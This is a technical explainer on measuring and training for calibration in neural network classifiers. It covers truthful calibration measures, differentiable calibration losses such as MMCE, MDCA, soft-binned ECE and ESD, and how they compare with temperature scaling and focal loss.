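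A network can have a good Brier score without using all the information in its inputs. In the earlier example, suppose half the hard images had a 90% chance of a correct prediction and the other half had a 10% chance. A network that could distinguish them would score 0.09 instead of 0.17. Statisticians call this difference grouping loss, because the first network grouped together inputs that had different chances of a correct prediction. The score of 0.17 alone doesn't show whether the remaining error is grouping loss or chance in the outcomes.

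### When the true probabilities score worse than a constant

With unlimited test data, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities and one who always reports the correct average both have a calibration error of zero. On a finite test set, the forecaster who reports the true probabilities usually has the higher error. A measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected error.

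In an example from Hartline and colleagues, the true probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Reporting them honestly gives an unbinned ECE of at least 1/3, and about 0.48 on average if the probabilities are spread evenly over that range.

A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has only one gap, between 0.5 and the overall share of events that happen. For T events, this gap averages about 0.4/√T, which is 0.04 for 100 events and 0.004 for 10,000. Even a forecaster who always reports 0.51, and is therefore miscalibrated, has a much lower calibration error than the honest forecaster.

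Binning reduces the penalty for honest reports but does not remove it. With ten equal-width bins and 1,000 events, the expected ECE is about 2.5% for the honest reports and about 1.3% for the constant forecast. The honest reports have a higher expected ECE because they fall into four bins, each with its own sampling noise, while the constant forecast falls into only one.

Hartline and colleagues prove a stronger result for ECE, binned ECE, the distance to calibration, and a related measure that Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008. For any set of predictions and outcomes, and not just in expectation, replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases the error. ECE cannot increase because gaps of opposite sign cancel when all predictions share one bin. In the earlier 100-prediction example, reporting the average confidence every time would lower the ECE from 0.08 to 0.04.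 Unlike mean replacement, this method needs no labels.

The question of truthfulness came from sequential forecasting, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next prediction. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster lowers her calibration error by hiding what she knows. The outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1, then always a 0, then a 1. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. The coin rarely lands on each side exactly half the time, so she usually has some calibration error.

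A strategic forecaster also begins each block with 0.5. If the coin gives 1, she reports 0.5 again for the second outcome, though she knows it will be 0. If it gives 0, she reports 0.5 for the third outcome, though she knows it will be 1. Exactly half of the events she assigned a probability of 0.5 then happen, so her calibration error is zero. Haghtalab and colleagues counter this by averaging the error over random subsets of the predictions. The forecaster can't know which earlier errors will count, so she gains little by offsetting them. Honest reporting is then optimal up to a constant factor.

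Proper scoring rules are truthful, but they don't measure calibration alone. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each flip of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, yet her Brier score stays at 0.25 however many flips she forecasts. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore also require that a calibration measure's average error for correct forecasts approach zero as the number of outcomes grows, a requirement that proper scoring rules don't meet.

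### The averaged two-bin error

Hartline and colleagues designed a measure that meets both requirements when all the outcomes are independent and all the predictions come first, as in an ordinary test of a network. Their averaged two-bin error puts a boundary q somewhere between 0 and 1 and adds up prediction minus outcome separately on each side. It squares the two sums, adds them, and divides by the square of the number of predictions T. The final value is the average over all positions of q:

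error = average over q of (1/T²) × [(Σ_{r_t < q} (r_t − y_t))² + (Σ_{r_t ≥ q} (r_t − y_t))²]

The previous section's fast approximation to the distance to calibration uses the same two bins but takes absolute values instead of squares. Only the squared version is truthful, and the proof relies on the variances of independent outcomes adding up.

Take any division of the predictions into groups that depends on the reports but not on the outcomes. If the forecaster reports the true probabilities p_t, the sum of p_t − y_t over a group has an expected value of zero, so its expected square equals its variance. The outcomes are independent, so this variance is the sum of p_t(1 − p_t) over the group. Adding the groups together gives the sum over all T predictions, whatever the grouping. If the forecaster reports something else, the expected square for each group is the same variance plus the square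 of the sum of r_t − p_t. The second part can't be negative, so no other report has a lower expected error:

expected error = error measured against the true probabilities + (1/T²) × Σ p_t(1 − p_t)

Binned ECE with squared gaps fails this test because it divides each bin's squared sum by its size. Each bin then adds about p(1 − p)/T of noise whatever its size, so a forecaster can lower the total by moving her reports into fewer bins. Equal-mass bins prevent this if the number of bins is fixed in advance and tied predictions go into bins at random. All bins then have the same size, which lets Hartline and colleagues show that the squared error with these bins is also truthful.

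The paper's example has two events with true probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the first does not happen and the second does. The honest forecaster predicts the true probabilities, so prediction minus outcome is 0.25 for the first event and −0.25 for the second. When the boundary q lies between 0.25 and 0.75, it separates the two events, and the squared sums total 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. For any other q, both events are on the same side and their errors cancel. The boundary separates the events half the time, so the average is 0.0625, and dividing by T² = 4 gives about 0.016. The table covers all four possible outcomes.

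| Outcomes | Probability | Reports of 0.25 and 0.75 | Reports of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| 1, 1 | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| 0, 1 | 9/16 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/16 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The honest forecaster now ties with the constant forecast instead of losing to it, because the two true probabilities happen to average exactly 0.5. If each event's true probability were instead drawn independently, with equal chances of being 0.25 or 0.75, some samples would contain two events with the same probability, and 0.5 would be wrong on average for those samples. The expected error would then be 0.094 for the honest forecaster and 0.125 for the constant forecast. Hartline and colleagues prove that whenever test inputs are drawn at random, only reporting the true probabilities achieves the lowest expected error.

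*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, 2025) extends truthful measures to more than two classes. It covers class-wise and full calibration and gives a correction for the top-class case. It shows that, among calibrated predictors, a more informative one never has a larger expected error. In its experiments, changing the number of bins could reverse the ranking of models under non-truthful confidence-based measures, while a truthful class-wise measure gave more stable rankings.

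### Uninformative networks on large test sets

The averaged two-bin error is truthful, but it is not a good measure of informativeness. Hartline and colleagues show that the expected value of this error for a calibrated predictor is the predictor's Brier score divided by the number of test inputs, so any calibrated predictor, informative or not, scores close to zero on a large test set. The table gives expected values for the three networks in the easy-and-hard example.

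| Confidence on easy and hard images | 10 test images | 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.000017 |
| 0.98 and 0.60 | 0.024 | 0.0066 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.021 | 0.000021 |

On 10,000 images, the uninformative network's calibration error is about 300 times lower than the overconfident network's, although its Brier score is worse. The honest network has the lowest expected calibration error, but its lead over the uninformative network is only 0.000004, and chance variation between test sets is more than four times as large. A larger test set doesn't help, because the lead and the chance variation shrink at the same rate. The honest network's lead in Brier score stays at 0.04 while the chance variation shrinks, so it becomes clear with enough data.

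The measure is better suited to testing whether a predictor is calibrated. Hartline and colleagues prove that, given T predictions, it can distinguish a calibrated predictor from one whose distance to calibration is a constant multiple of 1/√T, and that no measure can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The test takes time proportional to T.

There appears to be no published experiment that trains a network on the averaged two-bin error. In principle it could serve as a loss, since it changes continuously with the predictions. The algebra in Hartline and colleagues' proof also shows what such a loss would do. On random batches of T fresh examples,

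T × expected batch error = Brier score + (T − 1) × averaged two-bin error on unlimited data

The loss is the Brier score for a batch of one example, and the Brier score plus 127 times a calibration penalty for a batch of 128. Both terms are lowest at the true probabilities, so adding the penalty does not make a constant forecast optimal. But a heavy penalty could still slow training, because calibration error can rise as the network moves from an uninformative forecast to a good one. The formula also holds only for fresh examples, so it fails once the network has memorised its training labels.

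## How is calibration error turned into a training loss?

A network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. ECE is awkward to use as the loss because it depends on whether each prediction is correct and which bin its confidence falls in, and both are step functions of the parameters. A tiny change to the parameters usually alters neither, and when it does alter one, the ECE jumps. Some calibration losses smooth out these steps, while others keep them and rely on the gradient that remains.

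### The gradient with hard bins

Let c_i be the confidence of prediction i, and let a_i be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. With ordinary "hard" bins, each prediction belongs entirely to one bin, and the ECE of n predictions simplifies to

ECE = (1/n) × Σ_b |Σ_{i in b} (a_i − c_i)|

In an overconfident bin, the sum of the confidences c_i exceeds the number of correct answers, Σ a_i, so the bin adds (Σ c_i − Σ a_i)/n to the ECE. A tiny parameter change doesn't change any a_i, so the gradient comes only from the confidences. The derivative of ECE with respect to c_i is 1/n for every prediction in an overconfident bin and −1/n for every prediction in an underconfident one.

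Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds four predictions with confidences of 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, and three of them are right. The average confidence is 0.85 but the accuracy is 0.75, so the gradient pushes all four confidences down equally, including those of the three right predictions.

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the predicted class's logit is c_i − a_i, so training raises that logit when the prediction is right and lowers it when the prediction is wrong. Hard-binned ECE provides no such signal for individual predictions, which is one reason to add it to a task loss rather than train on it alone.

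Binning affects ECE only if some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. If every bin is overconfident, the gaps between confidence and accuracy all have the same sign, so ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy wherever the bin boundaries fall. Calibration losses are mostly meant to fix uniformly overconfident networks, and for these networks binned ECE has the same gradient as the single overall gap.

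Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, argue that hard-binned ECE is not trainable, because the derivative of bin membership is zero inside a bin and undefined at its edges. However, the gradient can still flow through the average confidence in each bin. Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *ESD*, added hard-binned ECE to the training loss and found that it worked on CIFAR-100, provided the batches were large.

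### Noise in a training batch

Training computes the loss on a small batch of examples at a time, and a batch is a very small test set. For a perfectly calibrated network with p = 0.8, the noise-floor formula for 128 predictions in 15 evenly filled bins gives

0.8 × sqrt(0.8 × 0.2 × 15/128) ≈ 0.11

The network has a measured calibration error of about 11% on a typical batch, although its true error is zero. The sign of the gap in each bin is therefore random, and the derivative is 1/n or −1/n however small the gap is. The confidences in a bin go up after one batch and down after the next.

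The table shows this noise floor next to the results of Yoon and colleagues. The floor is calculated for 15 evenly filled bins and p = 0.8, so it only indicates how noise changes with batch size.

| Training loss | Batch size | Noise floor | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 512 | – | 68.6% | 22.4% |
| NLL + hard-binned ECE | 512 | 5.5% | 68.2% | 14.6% |
| NLL + hard-binned ECE | 256 | 7.7% | 67.9% | 18.1% |
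| NLL + hard-binned ECE | 128 | 11.0% | 68.1% | 21.0% |

The added loss removes about a third of the calibration error with batches of 512, but almost none with batches of 128. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the bias of ECE in small batches explains the difference. They give no NLL-only result for the smaller batches, so batch size may also have affected calibration in other ways.

Averaging over many batches doesn't remove all of this bias, because the loss uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a batch puts eight predictions in the top bin and each has a 95% chance of being right. All eight are right 66% of the time. If the network's confidence is 0.95 for each, the average gap is 0.066. If its confidence is 1, the average gap is 0.050. With 15 bins, the top bin starts at 0.933, so both confidence values fall inside it, and the loss is lower for the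 overconfident one.

Squared gaps don't have this problem. Chance still adds p(1 − p)/n_b to the expected squared gap, but that amount does not depend on the reported confidence c, so the expected squared gap is still smallest at c = p.

### Averages over the whole batch

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to use one bin. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*, add the difference between confidence and accuracy (DCA) over the batch to cross-entropy:

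DCA = |(1/n) Σ a_i − (1/n) Σ c_i|

This is ECE with a single bin, which lowers the noise floor for a batch of 128 at p = 0.8 from 11% to about 3%. The loss is meant to act when cross-entropy keeps falling but accuracy has stopped rising, because the network is then only becoming more confident. The gradient treats accuracy as a constant and passes only through the confidences, so it is the same for every confidence in the batch.

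With only one bin, overconfidence in some predictions cancels underconfidence in others. In the first section's 100-prediction example, the DCA is 0.04, and its gradient lowers all 100 confidences, although the 40 at 0.6 are already too low. ECE with separate bins would raise those 40 and lower the other 60. Another drawback, according to Liang and colleagues, is that the weight on the penalty has to be chosen separately for each model.

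*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, by Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), extends the idea to all K classes. Their loss, MDCA (multi-class difference of confidence and accuracy), compares the average probability of each class with the share of examples that belong to it. If p_ik is the probability the network gives class k on example i, and y_ik is 1 when k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, then

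MDCA = (1/K) × Σ_k |(1/n) Σ_i p_ik − (1/n) Σ_i y_ik|

The labels are fixed, so the gradient comes entirely from the probabilities. The derivative with respect to each p_ik is 1/(Kn) if the average probability of class k is too high and −1/(Kn) if it is too low. In practice DCA has a similar gradient, since both losses treat the second average as a constant, although Hebbalaguppe and colleagues call DCA non-differentiable and present MDCA's differentiability as an advantage. But DCA jumps when a predicted class changes from right to wrong, while MDCA does not depend on the predicted class and changes continuously.

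MDCA can miss overconfidence that DCA detects. For example, if two classes are equally common, a network could be 99% confident in every prediction but right only 80% of the time, with equally many mistakes in each direction. Its average probability for each class would be 0.5, which is exactly the class's frequency, so MDCA over the whole dataset would be zero even though the ECE would be 0.19.

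On a batch, chance imbalances give the loss something to work with. Write e_i for p_ik − y_ik, the network's error on class k. If the loss squared its gaps, its expected value for that class on n fresh examples would be

(1/n) × average e² + (1 − 1/n) × (average e)²

The second term is zero for the symmetrical network, but the first is a Brier score divided by the batch size, and it penalises overconfident mistakes. MDCA uses absolute gaps and behaves similarly. For a batch of 128, MDCA averages about 0.031 for the network that always outputs a confidence of 0.99 and 0.028 for one that outputs a calibrated 0.80. The advantage of calibrated confidence is small and shrinks as the batch grows.

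### Kernels instead of bins

Aviral Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain introduced the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) in 2018. It has no bins and instead compares every pair of predictions, giving more weight to pairs with similar confidence:

MMCE² = (1/n²) × Σ_i Σ_j (a_i − c_i)(a_j − c_j) k(c_i, c_j)

The kernel k(c_i, c_j) = exp(−|c_i − c_j|/h) is 1 for equal confidences and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width h. The error a_i − c_i is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one, so correct and wrong predictions at similar confidences offset each other. If four correct predictions and one wrong one all have confidence 0.8, the errors are 0.2 four times and −0.8 once, which add up to zero, so MMCE is zero.

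Let g(c) = Σ_j (a_j − c_j) k(c, c_j). This is a smoothed gap, positive where the network is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. With correctness held constant, the derivative of MMCE² with respect to c_i is

(2/n²) × [−g(c_i) + (a_i − c_i) g′(c_i)]

The first term resembles the hard-bin gradient, except that it grows with the size of the gap. It lowers all confidences in an overconfident region and raises them in an underconfident one. The second term, which hard bins lack, arises because the kernel changes smoothly as a prediction moves. Its sign depends on whether the prediction is correct. It moves correct predictions towards confidence levels where the network is more overconfident, which raises the accuracy there, and moves incorrect predictions towards levels where it is less overconfident.

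Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain also proposed a weighted version for training sets on which the network makes few mistakes. In *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning*, Huang, Park and Simeone (2023) write this loss as the square root of a total of three sums, one for each type of pair in a batch with n_r right and n_w wrong predictions. Pairs of wrong predictions contribute c_i c_j k(c_i, c_j)/n_w², pairs of right predictions contribute (1 − c_i)(1 − c_j) k(c_i, c_j)/n_r², and mixed pairs, with i right and j wrong, contribute −2(1 − c_i) c_j k(c_i, c_j)/(n_r n_w).

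These weights give the wrong predictions as much total influence as the right ones, even when there are few wrong ones, so the weighted loss is no longer lowest for a calibrated network. If every prediction has the same confidence c, the loss is |2c − 1|. A network that always reports 0.8 and is right 80% of the time therefore has a loss of 0.6, and the loss reaches zero only at c = 0.5. The weighted loss is better understood as pulling confidence down while cross-entropy balances it, so the result depends on λ. The loss is also undefined for a batch without wrong predictions.

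A wide kernel also averages more predictions, which reduces noise but allows over- and underconfidence to cancel out. Yoon and colleagues varied the width between 0.2 and 0.8 and found that calibration was sensitive to it.

### Soft bins

Karandikar and colleagues keep the bins but let each prediction belong partly to several of them. For M bins with centres m_1, …, m_M, the share of a prediction with confidence c that belongs to bin b is a softmax over the squared distances to the centres:

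u_b(c) = exp(−(c − m_b)²/T) / Σ_b′ exp(−(c − m_b′)²/T)

As the softening parameter T approaches zero, soft bins become hard bins. With 15 bins and T = 0.01, a prediction at 0.81 belongs 36% to its own bin, 31% to the bin below and 17% to the bin above, with the rest spread over more distant bins. With T = 0.0001, it belongs almost entirely to its own bin. This T is unrelated to the temperature in temperature scaling.

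The accuracy and average confidence of a bin are now weighted averages, and the soft-binned ECE with absolute gaps is

SB-ECE = (1/n) × Σ_b |Σ_i u_b(c_i)(a_i − c_i)|

Let s_b be 1 if bin b is underconfident and −1 if it is overconfident. The derivative with respect to c_i is

(1/n) × Σ_b s_b [u_b′(c_i)(a_i − c_i) − u_b(c_i)]

As with MMCE, the second part moves every confidence in a region the same way, while the first depends on whether the individual prediction is right. But the first part disappears when the gap between confidence and accuracy has the same sign in every bin, because a prediction's shares add up to 1 and any increase in one bin is offset by decreases in others. For a uniformly overconfident network, soft-binned ECE therefore has the same value and gradient as DCA, and softening the bins helps only after the network has become underconfident in some region.

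That equivalence doesn't hold for the variant that Karandikar and colleagues used in their training experiments, which compares each bin's accuracy with every individual confidence rather than with the bin's average:

[(1/n) × Σ_i Σ_b u_b(c_i) |A_b − c_i|^q]^(1/q)

Here A_b is the soft accuracy of bin b and q sets the norm. This version is never smaller than the one that compares averages, because confidences above and below A_b in the same bin cannot cancel. It also pulls the confidences within a bin towards each other. If the bins are very wide, it pulls all predictions towards the same confidence, as in mean replacement.

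Soft bins alone don't reduce batch noise much, although a larger T pools more predictions in each bin. The user has to choose T and the number of bins as well as λ.

The same paper proposes a second loss, soft accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration (S-AvUC), that does not compare confidence with accuracy at all. It sorts predictions into accurate or inaccurate (A or I) and certain or uncertain (C or U), using the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability. With n_AU for the softened count of accurate but uncertain predictions, and so on, the loss is

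S-AvUC = log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC)/(n_AC + n_IU))

The gradient of S-AvUC lowers the entropy of right predictions and raises that of wrong ones. Krishnan and Tickoo's 2020 version of the loss made ordinary networks poorly calibrated. Its softened count of inaccurate, certain predictions included the factor 1 − c_i, where c_i is the confidence, so the network could lower the loss by becoming more confident in its mistakes. Karandikar and colleagues removed the factor, but calibration still does not minimise the loss. If a group of predictions at 0.8 confidence is right 80% of the time, it is calibrated, yet the loss penalises the low-entropy mistakes in it. S-AvUC rewards separating right from wrong predictions, and any effect on calibration is indirect.

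### An unbiased estimate without bins

The expected squared difference (ESD), by Yoon and colleagues, uses cumulative sums instead of bins. Take all predictions with confidence up to some threshold t and add up a_i − c_i. For a calibrated network, the expected total is zero at every threshold. ESD uses each prediction's confidence in turn as the threshold, squares the resulting average and takes the mean:

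ESD = average over thresholds t of [average over predictions of 1(c ≤ t) × (a − c)]²

The indicator 1(c ≤ t) is 1 when the confidence c is at or below the threshold t and 0 otherwise. In the 100-prediction example, the inner average is 0.02 at threshold 0.6 and −0.04 at threshold 0.9, so the uncorrected ESD is 0.4 × 0.0004 + 0.6 × 0.0016 = 0.0011.

Noise inflates these squares in a small batch, as it inflates squared bin gaps. ESD estimates the inflation and subtracts it from each square, much as the debiased estimator does for bins. For each threshold, the inflation estimate is the variance of the terms in the inner average divided by the number of terms. The corrected loss is still noisy in individual batches, but on average it equals the true value, whatever the batch size.

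ESD has no width, softening parameter or number of bins, so the user only chooses λ. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, reducing the batch size did little harm to its calibration. On CIFAR-10, test ECE was 3.08% with batches of 512 and 2.93% with batches of 128, though it rose to 3.91% with batches of 64. The comparison with hard-binned ECE is indirect because they tested that loss on CIFAR-100.

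The indicator is a step function, like a bin edge, so the gradient moves all confidences below a threshold the same way and omits the effect of one prediction's confidence rising above another's. ESD still trains well, which supports the view of Yoon and colleagues that bias in small batches is a bigger obstacle than step functions.

### Making correctness smooth

All these losses treat correctness as fixed. To smooth it as well, Bohdal and colleagues developed a differentiable version of ECE (DECE), which replaces "right or wrong" with a soft rank. The rank of the correct class y is

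R_y = 1 + Σ_{k ≠ y} 1/(1 + exp((p_y − p_k)/τ))

Each class clearly more probable than y adds 1 to the rank R_y, and each class clearly less probable adds 0. The soft correctness is 2 − R_y, or 0 if that is negative. It is close to 1 when the correct class ranks first and close to 0 when that class ranks second or lower.

Huang, Park and Simeone apply a correctness score of this form to weighted MMCE, with τ = 0.01. Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.46, 0.45 and 0.09, and the second class is correct. The second class's rank is 1.73, so the soft correctness is 0.27 instead of 0. Raising the second probability slightly would increase the soft correctness, so the gradient now also pushes the network towards the right answer. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09, the rank is almost exactly 2 and the push is negligible, because at this τ the smoothing affects only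 near-ties.

That may be why smooth correctness and confidence scores change little. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on 20 topics, Huang and colleagues found that these scores lowered ECE without affecting accuracy. In his later thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), Huang calls the improvement modest and keeps the simpler version for the main experiments.

Wang and Golebiowski (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization*, replace the bins in DECE with a kernel estimator and call the result smooth expected calibration error (SECE):

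SECE = (1/n) × Σ_i |A(c_i) − c_i|, where A(c_i) = Σ_j a_j K(c_i, c_j) / Σ_j K(c_i, c_j)

The width of the Gaussian kernel K determines which confidences minimize the loss. If the kernel is so wide that A(c_i) is the overall accuracy, SECE is lowest when every confidence equals that accuracy, which again is mean replacement. If it is so narrow that A(c_i) is a_i, the loss becomes the average of |a_i − c_i|. Wang and Golebiowski describe this limit as the Brier score, but the Brier score squares the differences, which changes where the minimum lies. For a prediction with probability p of being right, the expected value of |a − c| is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. Whenever p is above 0.5, this is lowest at c = 1, so a very narrow kernel rewards full confidence in such predictions.

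### Segmentation

A segmentation network classifies every pixel of an image, or every voxel (three-dimensional pixel) of a scan. One scan can contain more than 100 million voxels, so even a batch of two provides far more predictions than a batch of 512 photographs. Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, use this to compute a calibration loss separately for each image, with hard bins. For C classes and M bins, their average calibration error is

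ACE = (1/(C × M)) × Σ_c Σ_m |o_cm − e_cm|

In bin m for class c, e_cm is the average predicted probability and o_cm is the share of voxels that actually belong to the class. This ACE differs from the adaptive calibration error of earlier sections, which has the same abbreviation. It weights every bin equally, whereas ECE weights bins by size and so mostly reflects the background voxels, which networks classify easily and with high confidence.

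Weighting bins equally also changes the gradient. If bin m holds n_m voxels, the derivative of the loss with respect to each voxel's probability is 1/(C × M × n_m) or its negative. A voxel in a bin of 100 therefore gets a gradient 10,000 times as large as a voxel in a bin of a million. This concentrates training on intermediate probabilities, which often occur at the boundaries of organs and tumours. But the smallest bins also give the noisiest estimates of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Neighbouring voxels tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective sample is smaller than the voxel count.

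Barfoot and colleagues also tested soft bins with triangular membership. These usually improved calibration more than hard bins did, but slightly reduced how well the segmentations matched the reference. Classes that are absent from an image caused problems for both versions, so the training loss excludes them.

### When the network has learned its training set

More voxels or a better estimator cannot help if the network is almost always right on its training examples. For example, if a network has a training accuracy of 99.9% and a test accuracy of 76%, a calibration loss computed on training data is lowest when average confidence is about 99.9%. If the network is equally confident on test images, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy there by about 24 percentage points. Networks are usually less confident on new inputs, which narrows this gap, but the loss does not bring it to zero.

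The penalty is then at best redundant, because cross-entropy already drives training confidence towards 1. Yoon and colleagues show that under cross-entropy alone, training ECE approaches zero while test ECE rises. The penalty can even do harm when weight decay or another regulariser holds training confidence at, say, 0.95, because a calibration loss on the same examples penalises this as underconfidence and pushes confidence up.

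Weighted MMCE addresses this by giving the few training mistakes more influence. A more direct remedy is to compute the calibration loss on examples that cross-entropy does not use. Karandikar and colleagues call this interleaved training, and Yoon and colleagues adopt it for ESD, MMCE and soft-binned ECE:

total loss = NLL(main part) + λ × calibration loss(held-out part)

They reserve 10% of the training data (4,500 of the 45,000 CIFAR training images) for the second term. The network has not learned these images' labels through cross-entropy, so its accuracy on them should be close to its test accuracy, and the calibration loss can detect overconfidence. However, this leaves less data for the cross-entropy term.

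The protection is also incomplete because training still adjusts the network's parameters using the reserved images, over up to 250 passes through the data. The network could therefore learn to be less confident on those images in particular. A calibration loss carries less information about each label than cross-entropy does, which should slow this down. The reserved images can't be used afterwards to test the network, including its calibration.

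Meta-learning limits how much of the network the held-out data can influence. In the method of Bohdal and colleagues, as Wang and Golebiowski describe it, the network trains on cross-entropy with a penalty on large parameters, and DECE on held-out batches adjusts only the strength of that penalty. Each round has two steps. The network first takes an ordinary training step of size η from its parameters θ to new parameters θ′. The method then computes the calibration loss L_cal of the updated network on a held-out batch and works out how a different penalty strength φ would have changed it. For the penalty φ × Σ θ², the derivative is

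dL_cal/dφ = −2η × Σ θ × (∂L_cal/∂θ′)

If smaller parameters would have reduced the held-out calibration error, this derivative is negative, and the method increases the penalty. Because the held-out data sets only a few penalty strengths, the network can memorise little of the held-out labels. Wang and Golebiowski give the held-out data more control by using SECE to train a small second network that sets a separate training parameter for each example. Both methods require extra computation because they differentiate through a training step.

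Early stopping avoids the problem by ending training before the network has memorised its examples, typically when a held-out loss stops improving. It needs no calibration loss, but it can reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Guo and colleagues, stopping at the lowest test NLL would have missed the last two percentage points of accuracy.

A calibration loss can also be used to fit a temperature after training. Karandikar and colleagues choose the temperature that minimises soft-binned ECE, rather than NLL, on held-out data. Only one parameter changes, so memorisation is not a concern.

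### Focal loss and label smoothing

Two older modifications of cross-entropy affect confidence without measuring calibration. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced for object detection, multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. If p is the probability of the correct class,

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

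With γ = 0, the focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 3, it is 0.087 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.9, so raising an already high probability barely reduces the loss. Mukhoti and colleagues showed in 2020 that the focal loss is at least as large as cross-entropy minus γ times the entropy of the predictions. Minimising the focal loss therefore tends to favour spread-out probabilities.

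Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. In a two-class problem where one class has a true probability of 0.9, focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest when the network outputs about 0.65 for that class. With unlimited data, it would produce an underconfident network. It can improve calibration in practice because this bias offsets the overconfidence that comes from memorising the training set.

Label smoothing changes the targets instead. With K classes, the correct class gets a target of 1 − α + α/K rather than 1, and each of the other classes gets α/K. For ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Cross-entropy on these targets is lowest at a confidence of 0.91, so training no longer pushes confidence towards 1, even if the network classifies every training example correctly.

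Each example has its own loss, so neither method needs bins, kernels or held-out batches, and neither has the noise of a batch estimate. But γ and α fix the size of the correction in advance. A target of 0.91 may suit a network with 90% test accuracy but could leave one with 98% test accuracy underconfident, and the loss would not reflect the difference. Karandikar and colleagues found that focal loss alone made their CIFAR-100 network underconfident on test images. Adding soft-binned ECE or S-AvUC brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

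## Does training on calibration error beat simpler ways of calibrating a network?

For an ordinary image classifier, training on calibration error usually doesn't beat simpler methods. Calibration losses often give lower ECE than plain cross-entropy, but so does temperature scaling, which takes seconds and needs no retraining. A calibration loss is therefore worth using only if it beats the temperature-scaled network. The gain should also appear in NLL or the Brier score, because the loss targets ECE, and mean replacement shows that ECE can fall while predictions get worse. Many published comparisons omit one or both of these checks.

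### The favourable results

Karandikar and colleagues reported the strongest early result in 2021. On CIFAR-100, their soft calibration losses cut ECE by 82% compared with cross-entropy alone, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. ECE was still 70% lower than with cross-entropy followed by rescaling after training. These figures are for ECE, which the losses approximate, so they don't measure how much the probabilities improved overall.

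Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues reported in 2022 that MDCA reached an ECE of 0.72% on CIFAR-100, against 1.90% for a competing method. On PACS, a dataset that tests networks on image styles missing from their training data, such as sketches, MDCA's ECE was 19.7% and the competing method's was 24.2%. MDCA did better, but it was still badly calibrated on PACS, with confidence off by about 20 percentage points on average.

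In medical segmentation, Barfoot and colleagues found in 2025 that their per-image losses lowered average calibration error compared with a standard segmentation loss. The version with hard bins largely preserved segmentation quality. Again, the loss and the main test metric were nearly the same quantity.

### MMCE and MDCA in later tests

Newer papers include these losses as baselines for their own methods. The researchers running these comparisons have no incentive to make the older losses look good, but they may have tuned those losses less carefully.

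In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested CIFAR networks that other researchers had trained with different losses. They then recalibrated each one with SMART, their own post-hoc method, which chooses a separate temperature for each prediction. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over four architectures.

| Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after SMART | NLL | NLL after SMART |
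|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.70 | 1.06 |
| MMCE | 77.3% | 16.7% | 1.2% | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| Label smoothing | 77.0% | 9.1% | 1.2% | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Brier score | 76.8% | 6.0% | 0.9% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 77.9% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

MMCE, the only calibration loss in the table, lowers ECE by 1.5 percentage points, while recalibrating the cross-entropy network lowers it by 17. On CIFAR-10, the MMCE networks had higher ECE and NLL than the cross-entropy networks on all four architectures. Across both datasets, MMCE raised NLL on five of the eight networks and lowered it on three, and the split was the same after SMART.

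One likely reason is that networks like these have learned their training images, so they show little overconfidence when a calibration loss is computed on those images. Karandikar and colleagues computed their loss on reserved images, which may explain much of why their results differ from these.

Training on the Brier score gave a lower ECE and NLL than MMCE on all eight networks, with no bins, kernel or penalty weight to choose. This may be because the Brier score pushes less strongly than cross-entropy towards higher confidence on images the network has already learned, which leaves the network less overconfident on them. When a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap between the two logits is −0.01 for cross-entropy and about −0.0004 for the Brier score, which is about 25 times weaker.

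A training loss can bring a benefit that ECE doesn't measure and recalibration doesn't supply. After SMART, every row of the table has an ECE of about 1%, close to the noise floor for 10,000 test images, yet the focal-loss networks have a much lower NLL than the cross-entropy networks. Top-class calibration error can't account for most of that difference, so the focal-loss networks must separate likely from unlikely classes better, or give better probabilities to the classes they didn't predict.

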